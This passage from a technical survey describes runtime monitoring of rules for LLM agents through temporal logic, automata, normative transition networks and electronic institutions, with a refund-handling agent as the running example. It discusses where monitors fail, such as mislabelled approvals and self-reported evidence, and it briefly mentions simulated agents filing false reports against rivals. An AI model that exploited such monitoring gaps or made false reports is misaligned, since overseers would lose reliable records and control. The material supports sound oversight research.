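Bauer and colleagues classify prefixes, the beginnings of traces. A prefix is good if it guarantees that the formula is true, bad if it guarantees that the formula is false, and ugly if no finite sequence of further events can guarantee either. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, so that a verdict always remains possible. Every prefix, including the empty one, is ugly for the version of rule 2 without a deadline.

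This problem is common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a public collection of real specifications. For more than 40 of them, the monitor had a single state and could only return "undecided".

Prohibitions are the easiest rules to monitor, because an agent breaks one at a particular step and the trace up to that step proves the violation. Researchers call such rules safety properties. If a correct monitor of a safety property raises no alarm during a complete run, the agent has obeyed the rule. Without its deadline, rule 2 could never trigger an alarm, so the absence of one would be no evidence that the agent had obeyed it. A simple goal such as "eventually refund" is the opposite of a prohibition, since a finite trace can prove success but never failure. Some more complicated formulas belong to neither group but are still monitorable.

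So every duty to act in the shop needs a deadline. Chopra and Singh restrict how designers write commitments to ensure the same thing.

Sometimes the shop can't change the wording, for instance because a contract only promises payment "in due course". For such cases, Bauer and colleagues split "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the rule would be satisfied if the trace ended there. Without the deadline, rule 2 would be presumably false on day 3, while the refund is outstanding, and presumably true after the payment. This helps an auditor who finds an unpaid refund in a closed file, although the auditor still has to judge whether the shop has taken too long.

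### Automata

Monitoring tools more often turn each formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive. The automaton for rule 1 needs three states. It starts in "undecided" and moves to "violated" if the agent pays without approval, or to "satisfied" if a supervisor approves. Once it reaches either of those two states, it stays there.

Bauer and colleagues show how to build such a machine for any LTL formula. They construct one automaton that accepts the infinite runs in which the formula is true and another that accepts those in which it is false. In each, they mark the states from which an accepted run is still possible. If the trace so far leads to no marked state in the first automaton, no continuation can make the formula true, and the verdict is "violated". If the same happens in the second, the verdict is "satisfied". They then combine the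 two automata and reduce the result to the smallest equivalent machine, which returns each verdict as soon as the trace determines it.

In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but this seems to be rare in practice. For the monitorable formulas in the collection, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula.

### Observers, monitors and transition networks

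*Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* (Modgil, Oren and colleagues, 2015) is a revision of *A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems* (2009). It takes norms written as records, such as those with a condition and a deadline, and translates each one into a small automaton called a transition network. Every network has the same five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. Labels on the arrows give the conditions for moving between states.

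When the parcel arrives on day 3, the monitor copies the abstract network for rule 2, fills in the details of this refund and moves the copy to "activated". The agent still has time, so the copy moves to "not violated". The payment on day 4 moves it to "expired", and because its previous state was "not violated", the monitor reports the duty as fulfilled. Each refund has its own copy, so the monitor can track thousands of cases at once.

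The monitor has to check for violations before it checks for expiry. If day 8 ends without a payment, the missed deadline both breaks the obligation and ends it. A monitor that checked for expiry first would go straight from "not violated" to "expired" and report the obligation as fulfilled. Modgil and colleagues, who use this order, give the example of a traffic warden who must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving the scene, and who leaves without doing either.

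A network can also return from "violated" to "not violated", as when a driver who must keep to the left strays to the right and comes back. The LTL formula "always on the left", however, becomes False at the first lapse and stays False. To count repeated violations, Alamdari and colleagues use a version of TRAC that restarts the formula after each verdict.

Modgil and colleagues also separate observation from judgment. Trusted observers report events, monitors compare the reports with the networks, and managers impose sanctions. The parties agree beforehand which observations count as keeping or breaking each norm, and whom they trust to report them. Without such an agreement, either side could cheat. For example, if a buyer owes a supplier money and the monitor relies on the supplier to report the payment, the supplier can keep quiet and have the buyer punished. If the monitor accepts a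 message from the buyer as proof, the buyer can send the message without paying. The bank is a better observer. By the same reasoning, the refund agent's monitor should learn of payments from the payment system, not from the agent's own messages.

### Choosing a method

Progression makes it easy to add a rule while the agent is running, because the monitor starts rewriting one more formula and has nothing to compile. *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (2013) also points out this advantage. The shop can add and remove transition networks during a run too, because they are independent of one another. Adding a rule is harder with automata mainly if the shop has compiled all its rules into one machine, which it must then rebuild. With any of these methods, a new rule starts without a history. If the shop introduced rule 1 at noon on day 4, and a supervisor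 had approved the refund on day 2, the monitor would wrongly report the payment as a violation unless it first replayed the earlier trace.

A monitor should also be able to explain its verdict. TRAC lists the steps at which the formula changed, with the input, the output and the new formula. For rule 1 this list has one entry, the payment at 14:00 on day 4. Alamdari and colleagues also value the leftover formula, because people can read it and the monitor can put it into the agent's prompt as a reminder of what is still due. In a transition network, the label on the last arrow gives the immediate cause of a violation. Modgil and colleagues call such explanations rudimentary because they leave out the surrounding circumstances, for example that a repair firm might have ordered from a banned manufacturer because the permitted one had no stock. An automaton built from many rules at once provides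 the least explanation, because its current state doesn't directly show which rule failed.

Automata need the least computation during the run because the heavy work happens beforehand, and each event then requires only a move to the next state. The computation that progression needs depends on how the formula grows, which *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring* counts as a higher overhead and *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (2018) describes as hard to predict. In the daily version of rule 2, each new parcel can add another countdown to the formula. This growth matters for software that produces thousands of events a second, but probably much less for a refund agent, whose language model takes far longer to write a message than a monitor takes to rewrite a few short formulas.

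### The soundness theorem

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound. If it returns "violated" after a finite history, no continuation of that history can satisfy the formula, and if it returns "satisfied", no continuation can violate it. The proof uses a theorem about progression from the journal version of *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2011).

Soundness doesn't mean that TRAC finds every violation at the first opportunity. Suppose one department requires that the agent eventually refund a customer, and another that it never do so. Together, the rules give

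◇refund ∧ □¬refund.

No run can satisfy this formula, so an automaton built from it would return "violated" at once. But progression leaves the formula unchanged at every step where no refund occurs, so the verdict stays "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues quote Andreas Bauer and Yliès Falcone's view that such cases are rare in real specifications.

TRAC doesn't read the agent's messages itself. It relies on a labelling function, which takes the inputs and outputs so far and returns the propositions that are true. The theorem assumes that this function never reports a false proposition and never misses a relevant true one. This is a modest assumption for a tool call such as the payment, but an approval may exist only as a sentence in a message. If the labelling function misclassified "I've asked my supervisor about your refund" as an approval on day 2, rule 1 would immediately become True.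 That verdict is final, so the payment on day 4 would not change it.

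## What happened when earlier monitoring systems were deployed?

Earlier multi-agent systems seldom needed a labelling function, because their designers made agents choose from a fixed set of message types. If a supervisor can approve a refund only by sending a message marked "approve", nobody has to interpret a sentence to identify the approval. From the mid-1990s, several groups built such systems for people outside their own laboratories, and most of the problems they ran into were not with the logic.

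### The FIPA language

In 1996, a group of companies founded the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) to write common specifications for agents from different makers. FIPA had more than 60 members from over 20 countries during its first decade, according to *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007). It made its library of message types a standard in December 2002 (FIPA, 2002).

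A FIPA message is a structured record, much like a tool call. A customer's agent that wants a hotel room sends a message of type "request". Other fields identify the sender, the receiver, the vocabulary ("Hotel") and the agreed sequence of messages this one belongs to. The content field holds the requested action, such as booking a suite from June to September. A monitor can read all these fields.

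A monitor can't check the conditions that FIPA attached to its message types, because FIPA defined them in a logic of beliefs and intentions. Each type has a precondition for sending it and an effect that the sender intends. To "inform" another agent of a fact, the sender must believe the fact and must not believe that the receiver already knows it. An agent that ends a negotiation by repeating "so the price is $5" therefore misuses the language, since both sides already know the price. FIPA also assumed that agents are always sincere, which Poslad considers unrealistic in electronic commerce.

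In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) described the problem of testing whether a program respects a communication language's meaning whenever it communicates. Checking the format of the messages is trivial, but checking their meaning requires a proof that the program satisfies the precondition for sending each message, as in ordinary program verification. FIPA's preconditions refer to the agent's beliefs and intentions, and nobody knew how to attribute these to a program, so testers could not construct the proof.

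Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a kind of knowledge that depends only on the states of the programs. Write s ∼ᵢ s′ if agent i is at the same point in its program, with the same values in memory, in the system states s and s′. Then

agent i knows φ in state s if φ is true in every state s′ such that s ∼ᵢ s′.

An agent may inform another of φ only if it knows φ in this sense. Suppose the refund agent were a conventional program that sets a variable called "approved" to 1 only after a supervisor approves the refund. In every state where the variable is 1, a supervisor has approved the refund, so the agent knows this and may tell the customer. A tester can prove it from the code. Wooldridge's language also has a "commit" message, which an agent may send only if it knows it will perform a given action before a given condition comes true.

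Wooldridge offered the language as a proof of concept. Testing whether an agent complies with it requires the agent's code, which a buyer in an open market can't demand from a seller. A year later, in *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages* (2000), Wooldridge looked for definitions that would let an independent observer determine whether an agent complies. Singh's commitments are one answer, because anyone who sees the messages can track the commitments.

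FIPA's definitions also bind only the sender. The receiver of a request may ignore it without breaking a rule, and the sender doesn't learn whether the request had its intended effect. Even a monitor that could read every agent's beliefs would have no rule to apply to a seller who takes an order and does nothing.

People still used the language. In a 2003 internet survey, Poslad found 80 projects that reported using FIPA's specifications. A European project called Agentcities ran an open test network from 2001 to 2003, and developers connected close to 150 multi-agent systems to it. In tests at FIPA meetings in 1999 and 2001, agents built with three different software toolkits exchanged messages successfully after minor changes to the specifications.

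The definitions caused more trouble than the format. FACTS, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2000, tried the specifications in a travel market, electronic trading and broadcasting. The travel team reported that the specifications reduced the work needed to connect applications. But conventional developers working on the broadcasting application found beliefs and intentions complex, and often couldn't tell an intention from a desire when writing the program. The developers of MARINER, a system for controlling the load on telephone networks, complained that they didn't know whether the definitions were advice to programmers or conditions that the agents had to satisfy.

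According to Poslad, most application developers took a message's meaning from its place in an agreed sequence rather than from the formal definitions. For example, a "propose" message that follows a call for proposals is a bid. FIPA had standardised several such sequences, including auctions and a tendering procedure, and an outsider can check whether an agent follows one. The outsider still can't check whether the bidder was sincere, but this may not matter to a buyer who wants the goods delivered.

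The FIPA standard also had no message types for permitting or forbidding an action, and developers had to simulate promises with types such as "agree". In the early 2000s, FIPA's members discussed a semantics based on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, but they never developed it into a standard. The supervisor in the refund shop would have had to express an approval through another type of message, and the monitor would have had to read the message's content to find it.

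In 2007, Poslad thought widespread deployment of multi-agent systems was still some time off. A 2004 European roadmap had forecast fully open systems from about 2009. By then, web standards bodies with far more resources had begun to work on some of the same problems. Developers worked around FIPA's unverifiable definitions, but the record doesn't show that these definitions held FIPA back commercially.

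### Fish auctions and government contracts

The designers of electronic institutions made no assumptions about what agents believe or intend. Noriega (2007), in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, requires only that the participants, whether people or programs, can communicate. Inside the institution, they act only by sending messages in a shared language whose meaning the institution fixes. Noriega also assumes that the same kinds of exchange recur, since otherwise nobody would bother to regulate them.

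Fish auctions fit these assumptions unusually well. In Blanes, on the Catalan coast, the local fleet unloads its catch every day at an auction house, where staff label each box with its weight, variety and quality. The auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer says "mine", which commits the buyer to pay for the box. The auction house lets people bid only if they have enough credit.

Noriega and others at an AI research institute near Barcelona turned this procedure into software and found that rules made for people needed additions. Two programs with the same buying strategy can bid at the same instant, which would deadlock the auction, so the designers needed a way to break ties. They also had to adapt the clock to bidders that react far faster than people.

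The software grew into MASFIT, which let remote buyers bid in several ports at once. *Fencing the Open Fields* (Noriega, 2006) describes it as a joint venture between the Catalan regional government, the fish markets of three ports and AUTEC, a firm that supplied auction equipment. The markets insisted that bidding in the hall continue exactly as before and that remote buyers follow the same rules. Each buyer could send one or more software agents, and the auction house attached a program called a governor to each agent. All information between an agent and the auctions passed through its governor, so the agent couldn't send a message that the rules didn't allow.

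In 2006, MASFIT was working and users were testing it, but commercial deployment still depended on AUTEC's business model. A year later, Noriega called it a production system. It is unclear from either description how many buyers came to rely on it. It is documented that the designers reproduced an existing market's rules closely enough for people in the hall and remote agents to bid for the same boxes.

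The governor controls only the messages that pass through it. The auction depends on fishermen bringing their catch to the auction house instead of selling it directly to buyers, and Noriega notes that contracts usually secure such conventions. A fisherman who sells a few boxes on the quay sends no message, so the software has nothing to check.

The fixed vocabulary also limits what participants can say. If the refund shop were an electronic institution, the agent would make its promise on day 1 by choosing "promise refund" and filling in the amount, and a monitor could start tracking the commitment without interpreting any text. But the customer would also have to choose from a menu, and could report that the parcel had arrived damaged and offer to accept half the money only if the designers had included those options.

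Compranet, the Mexican government's online procurement system, is an example of a fixed procedure used on a national scale. Noriega treats it as an electronic institution in the broad sense. Officials designed it in 1995, introduced it gradually from 1996 and completed it around 2002. By law, every federal ministry and state-owned company, including the national oil company, had to use it for purchases, services and construction contracts.

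All purchases follow essentially the same steps. An agency publishes a call, suppliers buy the detailed requirements and ask questions, and every bidder sees the answers. Bids stay secret until the agency awards the contract, and then the system publishes the winning bid. The system enforces the deadlines and keeps an electronic document from each step for appeals and audits. Once the work begins, the Comptroller's Office registers and audits the contract's milestones.

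Unlike the refund shop's auditor, an auditor of Compranet therefore has a document for every approval. The reason is as much legal as technical. An agency that took bids by telephone would be breaking the law, and a supplier that stayed out of the system would lose access to federal contracts, whereas MASFIT had to attract its users.

Compranet's participants were people and organisations, and MASFIT's software agents followed strategies that their owners had chosen. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested whether a rule-enforcing institution would still work with language models as participants. They built a simulated mining settlement where five inhabitants have standing duties, such as drawing water and hauling ore. A central ledger checks each attempted action against the state of the simulated world and either accepts it or refuses it with a reason.

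Marsden and colleagues first ran the settlement with scripted inhabitants, then replaced them all with a language model. The inhabitants' behaviour changed a great deal, but the ledger's guarantees held. It never accepted the same piece of work twice or a false claim that a duty was complete. The language-model inhabitants made 2,581 claims of completion, none of them false, so they hardly tested whether the ledger could catch a false one. The experimenters tested this better by feeding false information to scripted inhabitants that trusted its source. Each run then produced about 900 futile actions, and the ledger refused all 5,455 of the resulting attempts.

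The experiment covers one simulated world, with three runs for each condition, and Marsden and colleagues didn't test a capable agent that was trying to get around the rules. The ledger could also use the simulation's complete and correct record of its world, which no shop has. When an inhabitant claimed to have hauled the ore, the ledger could check where the ore was.

### The CONTRACT project

The European CONTRACT project worked on electronic contracts between trading companies, which have no Comptroller's Office overseeing them both. In one of its examples, from the aerospace industry, an engine manufacturer promises an airline that working engines will be available for its planes. The manufacturer relies on service sites at airports to keep this promise, and they must repair engines within a fixed time. The airline may also forbid parts from certain suppliers, and the ban then applies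 to the service sites too.

Modgil and colleagues built the monitor described in the previous section partly for contracts like this one. They first asked why a company would agree to be monitored. A company has reason to refuse if it might be penalized despite complying, or if its partner might break the contract and escape the penalty. The rule about what counts as evidence can cause either problem. In their example, a supplier can hide a payment or a buyer can falsely announce one.

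Modgil and colleagues' remedy is for the parties to agree in advance on evidence and observers. Recording this agreement also makes a penalty harder to contest in court. The parties may not fully trust the observer either, so Modgil and colleagues suggest placing it under norms of its own. In their example, an eBay customer is more willing to accept payment reports from PayPal, which eBay owned at the time, if PayPal faces sanctions for false ones.

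Before the first engine goes in for repair, the companies must settle which events matter for each clause and who reports them. The monitor then attaches the name of the trusted observer to each condition it checks, because the same event may count in one contract only if the bank reports it and in another only if the customer does. This work is sensible for a contract that covers hundreds of repairs over several years, but harder to justify for a single sale.

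In the proof-of-concept implementation, software agents played the parties to an aerospace contract, and the monitor tracked clauses from the contract as the agents interacted. This showed that a program can monitor such clauses once somebody has translated them and supplied the observations. Because the suppliers were simulated, the test couldn't establish whether an airline's real suppliers would make the commercial decision to open their repair records to a shared monitor.

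One of Modgil and colleagues' simpler examples also shows that detecting a violation may not show who is responsible for it. A company's buyer and its finance department share an obligation. Within seven days of hearing that the goods are in stock, either the buyer must cancel the order, or the buyer must accept it and the finance department must pay. If the buyer accepts on day 2 and no payment follows, the monitor correctly reports a violation by the pair, but the finance department may have forgotten to pay, or the buyer may have forgotten to tell it about the order.

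### What remained unsolved in 2018

By 2018, researchers had published many designs for systems governed by norms, but most treated the monitor as an abstract component, and few people had built one. One exception was ComMon, a monitor for commitments that used a version of the event calculus that handles real deadlines. It drew each commitment as a bar that changed colour as the commitment was made, kept or broken. Researchers used ComMon and related tools in several projects.

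To get companies to use such tools, researchers also still had to show that their methods worked when participants cooperated only partly, and to convince senior managers that describing their business in terms of norms was worth the effort.

Much of the remaining work concerned monitors that miss events or make mistakes. In very large systems, checking every event may be impossible, so a monitor might detect violations only with some probability, and designers would have to set sanctions with that probability in mind. Some norms also refer to conditions that nobody can observe, or that a computer could check in principle but not in a reasonable time. A more expressive rule language generally makes such checks slower.

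A small change in how a system records and uses evidence can greatly reduce such mistakes. In another experiment in the simulated settlement, Marsden and colleagues had saboteurs cut the supports of mine faces at night, and a tribunal had to explain each collapse. In one version, a warning sign at the mine face didn't record the reading it had replaced, so the tribunal couldn't tell a sudden change from a long-standing problem. It blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 sabotage cases. When the experimenters added the earlier reading to the record and had the tribunal closely examine any face whose reading had jumped, the number fell to 4. The number of unexplained cases stayed at 28, so the tribunal hadn't reduced its errors by leaving more cases unexplained. No language model took part in this experiment, and the experimenters left the inhabitants' own reasoning unchanged.

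Monitoring also depends on agents that may have no incentive to help. Watching others takes time and computing power, and reporting what they see may harm their own interests. Researchers had started to use game theory to study these incentives, but had no general way to make honest reporting worthwhile for the agents.

Even when a monitor correctly detected a violation, the agent that broke the norm may not have been at fault, for instance because another agent gave it false information. If a norm protects a whole group, it may also be unclear who can complain about a violation or release an agent from the norm. The existing tools mostly checked norms about states, such as "the parts store is never empty", although many rules in contracts and laws concern actions and the order in which people perform them.

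### Old obstacles and new agents

Language models should help most with the problem of closed vocabularies. Customers could write as they please, and a language model could translate their messages into the institution's own terms. The customer with the damaged parcel could then be understood even if no menu had an option for the case, as long as the institution had some rule for partial refunds. A model might also help to draft the formal rules. It can make mistakes in both uses, and a mistaken translation leads a sound monitor to a wrong verdict.

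Agents should also be easier to connect. The developers in FACTS struggled to write programs that fitted FIPA's account of communication, and MASFIT's designers gave buyers a toolkit for building agents that followed the auction's rules. The language models in Marsden and colleagues' settlement received only the institution's announcements and events, as text. When two inhabitants wanted the same work, the models stopped trying after a refusal, while the scripted inhabitants, which the experimenters had designed for this world, tried again about 41 times.

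The problem of beliefs and intentions remains. A language model can write "I believe the refund is approved", but that message doesn't reveal a belief an outsider could check. Wooldridge's definition of knowledge is little help either. By that definition, the agent doesn't know the refund is approved, because its memory is mostly text it has received, and the same text could be there whether a supervisor approved the refund or a customer falsely claimed that one had. To give the agent that knowledge, the shop would have to design the surrounding software so that approval messages can come only from the approval system.

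Like older monitors, a language model cannot recover events that nobody recorded, such as the telephone approval and the sale on the quay. It may infer that a call probably took place, but such a guess is poor evidence for a penalty.

The incentive to take part in monitoring depends on who is monitoring whom. A shop that audits its own refund agent needs nobody's consent, since it controls the agent, the payment system and the records of both. In this respect, the shop is in an easier position than the companies in the CONTRACT project were. It faces the same difficulty as those companies when its agent deals with a supplier's agent, because each company holds part of the record and may prefer to keep it private.

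Some obstacles are likely to get worse. An agent that writes fluent English can produce a convincing excuse or accusation with almost no effort, and some of the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations filed false reports against rivals. Blame also becomes harder to assign when an agent acts on another's loosely worded summary and nobody can tell whether the summary was wrong or the agent misunderstood it.

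The earlier systems also relied on repetition, which the work of LLM agents doesn't always involve. The auction house sold fish the same way every day, and Compranet put every purchase through the same steps, so their designers could decide once what each message would count as. Refunds are repetitive enough for this to work. But companies also give LLM agents tasks that nobody has done in quite that form before, such as negotiating an unusual contract or reorganising a department's files. The parties to such a task can't agree beforehand on what every event will count as, because they don't yet know which events will occur.

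## Can these formal languages express the rules that LLM agents must follow?

Even if a monitor receives the right events for any task the agent takes on, someone still has to write each rule in a language that the monitor can evaluate. Some rules need a more expressive language than others.

### From a simple ban to a time limit

The simplest rule bans one action. If the shop never wanted the agent to pay the $620, it could write □¬pay. Almost any policy language can express this, and so can a list of tools the agent may not call.

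A rule about the order of events needs a language with some memory, because whether the agent may pay now depends on what happened earlier. In LTL, rule 1 is ¬pay W approve. This works for one refund, but a shop handles thousands. If "approve" meant any approval, a supervisor who approved one $510 refund in January would make the formula True, and the agent could then pay anything for the rest of the year without violating the rule.

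First-order temporal logic adds variables that stand for particular objects. If r is a refund and a is an amount, rule 1 becomes

∀r ∀a (a > 500 → (¬pay(r, a) W approve(r, a))),

where ∀ means "for every". The approval must now match both the refund and the sum. If the supervisor approves $520 and the agent pays $620, the agent has broken the rule. It has also broken the rule if the supervisor approves $650, so the shop must decide whether an approval covers smaller sums. And if the agent pays an approved $620 twice, the formula stays true, so the shop needs another rule against paying twice.

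*Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance* (Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues, 2008) used a restricted logic of this kind to check the records of US blood banks against federal regulations. A blood bank's database contains objects, such as donors and donations, and facts about them that change over time. The formulas have variables but no quantifiers, and each formula must hold for every object. The logic can therefore express "every donation must be tested", but it could express "some supervisor must approve" only if the shop recorded the approval as a simple fact about the refund.

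Rule 2 also needs a time limit. Metric temporal logic, which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, attaches an interval to each temporal operator, so that ◇[0, 5 days] φ means "φ comes true within five days from now". With variables as well, rule 2 becomes

□ ∀r ∀a ((return(r) ∧ promised(r, a)) → ◇[0, 5 days] pay(r, a)).

Here "return" means the parcel's arrival, and "promised" becomes true when the agent makes the promise and stays true. The shop no longer has to count daily steps or add deadline events to the trace, but it must define "five days". If the parcel arrives at 10:00 on day 3, 120 hours end at 10:00 on day 8, but the shop may think it has until midnight.

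### Duties that follow a violation

Rule 3 fits the same language:

□ ∀r ∀a ((pay(r, a) ∧ a > 500 ∧ ¬approved(r, a)) → ◇[0, 24 hours] report(r)).

The monitor treats the earlier violation as another condition. However, the shop should keep its formulas separate. If it joined all three rules with "and", the combined formula would become False when the agent paid on day 4, and would stay False whether or not the agent then reported the payment.

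Contrary-to-duty obligations gave logicians more trouble than this suggests. The best-known puzzle comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1963. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, give it in this form:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them to expect him.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them to expect him.
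4. He doesn't go.

These four sentences are consistent in English. In standard deontic logic, where O means "it ought to be that", they become O go, O(go → tell), ¬go → O¬tell, and ¬go. The first two formulas imply O tell, because O p and O(p → q) together imply O q. The last two imply O¬tell. But an axiom of the logic rules out contradictory obligations, so the four formulas are inconsistent.

The shop would face the same puzzle if finance wanted no reports about approved payments. The agent ought to get approval, and it ought to be that if the agent gets approval, it sends no report. If it doesn't get approval, it ought to send one. Once the agent has paid without approval, it follows in standard deontic logic that it ought both to send a report and not to send one. The metric formula for rule 3 avoids this contradiction because the duty it expresses depends only on what the agent actually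 did.

Gupta and colleagues propose a solution using answer set programming, a way of writing rules from which a solver computes the consistent sets of facts. They treat each obligation as a constraint on these sets, and drop the constraint if the facts show that someone has violated the obligation. Since Jones doesn't go, his duty to go lapses, and the only acceptable outcome left is for him not to tell the neighbours he is coming. An auditor would still want a record of the violated duty. One version of their program would allow this, because it derives a fact called "ignore_obligation" whenever the duty lapses.

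Some logicians have tried to solve the puzzle by giving each duty its own time. That would help with rule 3, since the agent pays at one moment and reports later. It doesn't help in another case that Gupta and colleagues describe, in which there is a dog although there ought not to be one. There ought to be a warning sign if there is a dog, and no sign if there isn't.

### Exceptions, conflicts and vague standards

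Suppose that the shop exempts recalled products from rule 1. It can add the exception as a condition:

∀r ∀a ((a > 500 ∧ ¬recalled(r)) → (¬pay(r, a) W approve(r, a))).

Merging a rule with its exceptions becomes impractical when there are many exceptions. One of the blood bank regulations requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, "except as specified" in another clause, which exempts source plasma. A programmer could merge the two into "every donation that isn't source plasma must be tested". But the full clause has six exceptions, some with their own qualifications, and a merged rule can be exponentially longer than the original text.

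Dinesh and colleagues therefore let one clause refer to another. They write the testing rule roughly as

donation(x) ∧ ¬by₂(¬◇test(x)) ⇝ ◇test(x).

In words, if x is a donation and clause 2 doesn't allow the bank to leave it untested, the bank must eventually test it. Clause 2 only gives a permission, so the bank can't violate it, and it matters only through the clauses that refer to it. Working out such references can take a lot of computation. Dinesh and colleagues make the task practical with a simplifying assumption based on their study of the regulations.

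A waiver lifts a duty that is already in force, for example when finance tells the agent it doesn't need to report the $620. The shop can allow for this by replacing "report(r)" in rule 3 with "report(r) ∨ waived(r)", as long as only a message from finance can make "waived" true.

Rules can also conflict when each is sensible on its own. If the parcel is back and every supervisor is on holiday until day 9, rule 2 requires the agent to pay by day 8 and rule 1 forbids it, so by the deadline the two rules together require pay(r, 620) ∧ ¬pay(r, 620). Temporal logic can reveal the conflict, but the shop has to resolve it. It could rewrite rule 2 so that it doesn't apply without an approval, or state "rule 1 > rule 2" once in a defeasible logic, a logic with priorities in which a conclusion stands only until a stronger rule defeats it.

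A vague standard such as "be courteous" is easy to write:

□ ∀m (message(m) → courteous(m)).

The formula is simple because all the difficulty is in deciding whether a message is "courteous". Temporal operators can't help a monitor decide whether "as I have already explained" is rude. The shop could instead use rules that are easier to check, such as greeting customers by name and answering within a day, but an agent can follow both and still be insulting.

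Official standards have the same problem. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) cites a certification standard for AI agents that requires companies to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". A monitor can apply this rule only after the company has listed the actions it authorises.

| Rule type | Example from the shop | Language that can express it | What the shop still has to settle |
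|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on one action | Never pay the $620 | LTL, or a list of blocked tools | Nothing, if the action is a tool call |
| Order of events | No payment before approval | LTL | Which approval belongs to which payment |
| Condition on a particular refund | The approval must be for this refund and this sum | First-order temporal logic | Whether approval of a larger sum is enough |
| Time limit | Pay within five days | Metric temporal logic | How to count the days |
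| Contrary-to-duty obligation | Report an unapproved payment | Metric first-order temporal logic, or a deontic temporal logic | Whether the report makes up for the payment |
| Exception or waiver | No approval needed for recalled products | Temporal logic with extra conditions or with references between rules | Who may grant it |
| Conflict between rules | A refund falls due while no supervisor is available | Temporal logic to detect it, a logic with priorities to resolve it | Which rule should win |
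| Vague standard | Be courteous | Any of these, once someone has labelled the messages | What counts as courteous |

### A challenge to temporal logic

Reporting an unapproved refund doesn't make the payment acceptable, but in some laws a later act does excuse an earlier violation. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, used such a law to argue that LTL may be unsuitable for real norms. He invented a privacy act with three sections, modelled on Australian legislation:

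1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Anyone who collects personal information illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

An organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then realises its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. This excuses the illegal collection of the personal information, but the organisation never had permission to collect it, so Section 3 still applies and collecting the medical information is illegal. Governatori described the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed without hesitation.

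In the LTL translation of the act, A means that the organisation collects personal information, B that it destroys that information, C that it has a court order, and D that it collects medical information. A prohibition applies continuously, so Governatori writes "A is forbidden" as □¬A ("always not A"). Deontic logic usually counts an act as permitted if it isn't forbidden. The negation of □¬A is equivalent to ◇A, so he writes "A is permitted" as ◇A, which literally means that A will eventually happen.

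He also introduces an operator for compensation. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ is always true, or if φ fails at some step and ψ is true then or later. The act becomes four formulas, and all of them are true in the run just described:

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why it is true in this run |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, collecting personal information is a violation, and destroying the information compensates for it | The organisation collects the information and later destroys it |
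| C → ◇A | With a court order, the organisation may collect personal information | There is no court order |
| □¬A → □¬D | If it may not collect personal information, it may not collect medical information | It does collect personal information, so □¬A is false |
| ◇A → ◇D | If it may collect personal information, it may collect medical information | It collects both |

By this test, the organisation has complied with the act. The translation goes wrong in the third formula. The organisation breaks the ban on collecting personal information, which makes □¬A false, so the ban on collecting medical information no longer has any effect.

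Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the example refutes only this translation. Permission to do something doesn't mean that it will eventually happen, so they were not surprised that the formulas gave a wrong answer. They used ordinary LTL to sort every possible run into one of three classes:

- Fully compliant: □(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)). At every step there is a court order, or the organisation collects nothing.
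- Weakly compliant: ◇(¬C ∧ A) ∧ □((¬C ∧ A) → ◇B) ∧ □(¬C → ¬D). The organisation collects personal information illegally at least once but always destroys it later, and it never collects medical information without a court order.
- Violating: ◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B))). Without a court order, the organisation collects medical information, or collects personal information that it never destroys.

The disputed run is a violation because D is true at a step where C is false. A monitor could report it at that step, before the organisation had destroyed anything. The other kind of violation needs a deadline, and Alechina and colleagues point out that a real law would set one.

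Their reply settles the question for someone who only wants to detect violations, because LTL can describe exactly the runs that break this act, and a monitor needs nothing more. Governatori had conceded part of this in his own paper, writing that the example shows one formalisation to be unsuitable but doesn't prove that LTL cannot represent the scenario. He also agreed that ◇ is a poor way to express permission, but argued that LTL has no better candidate.

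Governatori has a stronger point about who does the reasoning. Section 3 refers to a permission, but the formulas that Alechina and colleagues wrote don't contain one. The researchers worked out themselves that the organisation has permission exactly when it has a court order, and wrote C in place of the permission. Governatori regards this kind of approach as useless, because people must first do the legal reasoning that the logic was supposed to do.

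"Useless" is too strong, since a person can do the reasoning once and a program can then check a million runs. But the formulas are harder to maintain than the law. Suppose the shop lets its agent add a $20 voucher to any refund that it has permission to pay. In LTL, the shop would have to copy the conditions for paying a refund into the voucher rule, and if it later let team leaders approve refunds too, it would have to remember to change both rules. The references that Dinesh and colleagues use would avoid this by letting the voucher rule refer to the rule that grants permission. That permission depends on the approval, not on whether the agent has paid.

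### Obligations as part of the logic

More recent logics have separate symbols for obligation and prohibition, so users needn't express them through "always" and "eventually". *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) presents one such logic, DeoTEL. It combines temporal operators, the symbols O ("obligatory") and F ("forbidden"), and a form of default reasoning, in which a conclusion holds unless there is evidence against it.

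DeoTEL distinguishes a duty to keep something true until a certain event from a duty to do something at least once before it. Written M(φ, e) and A(φ, e), a simplified version of its notation, these give the shop two short rules:

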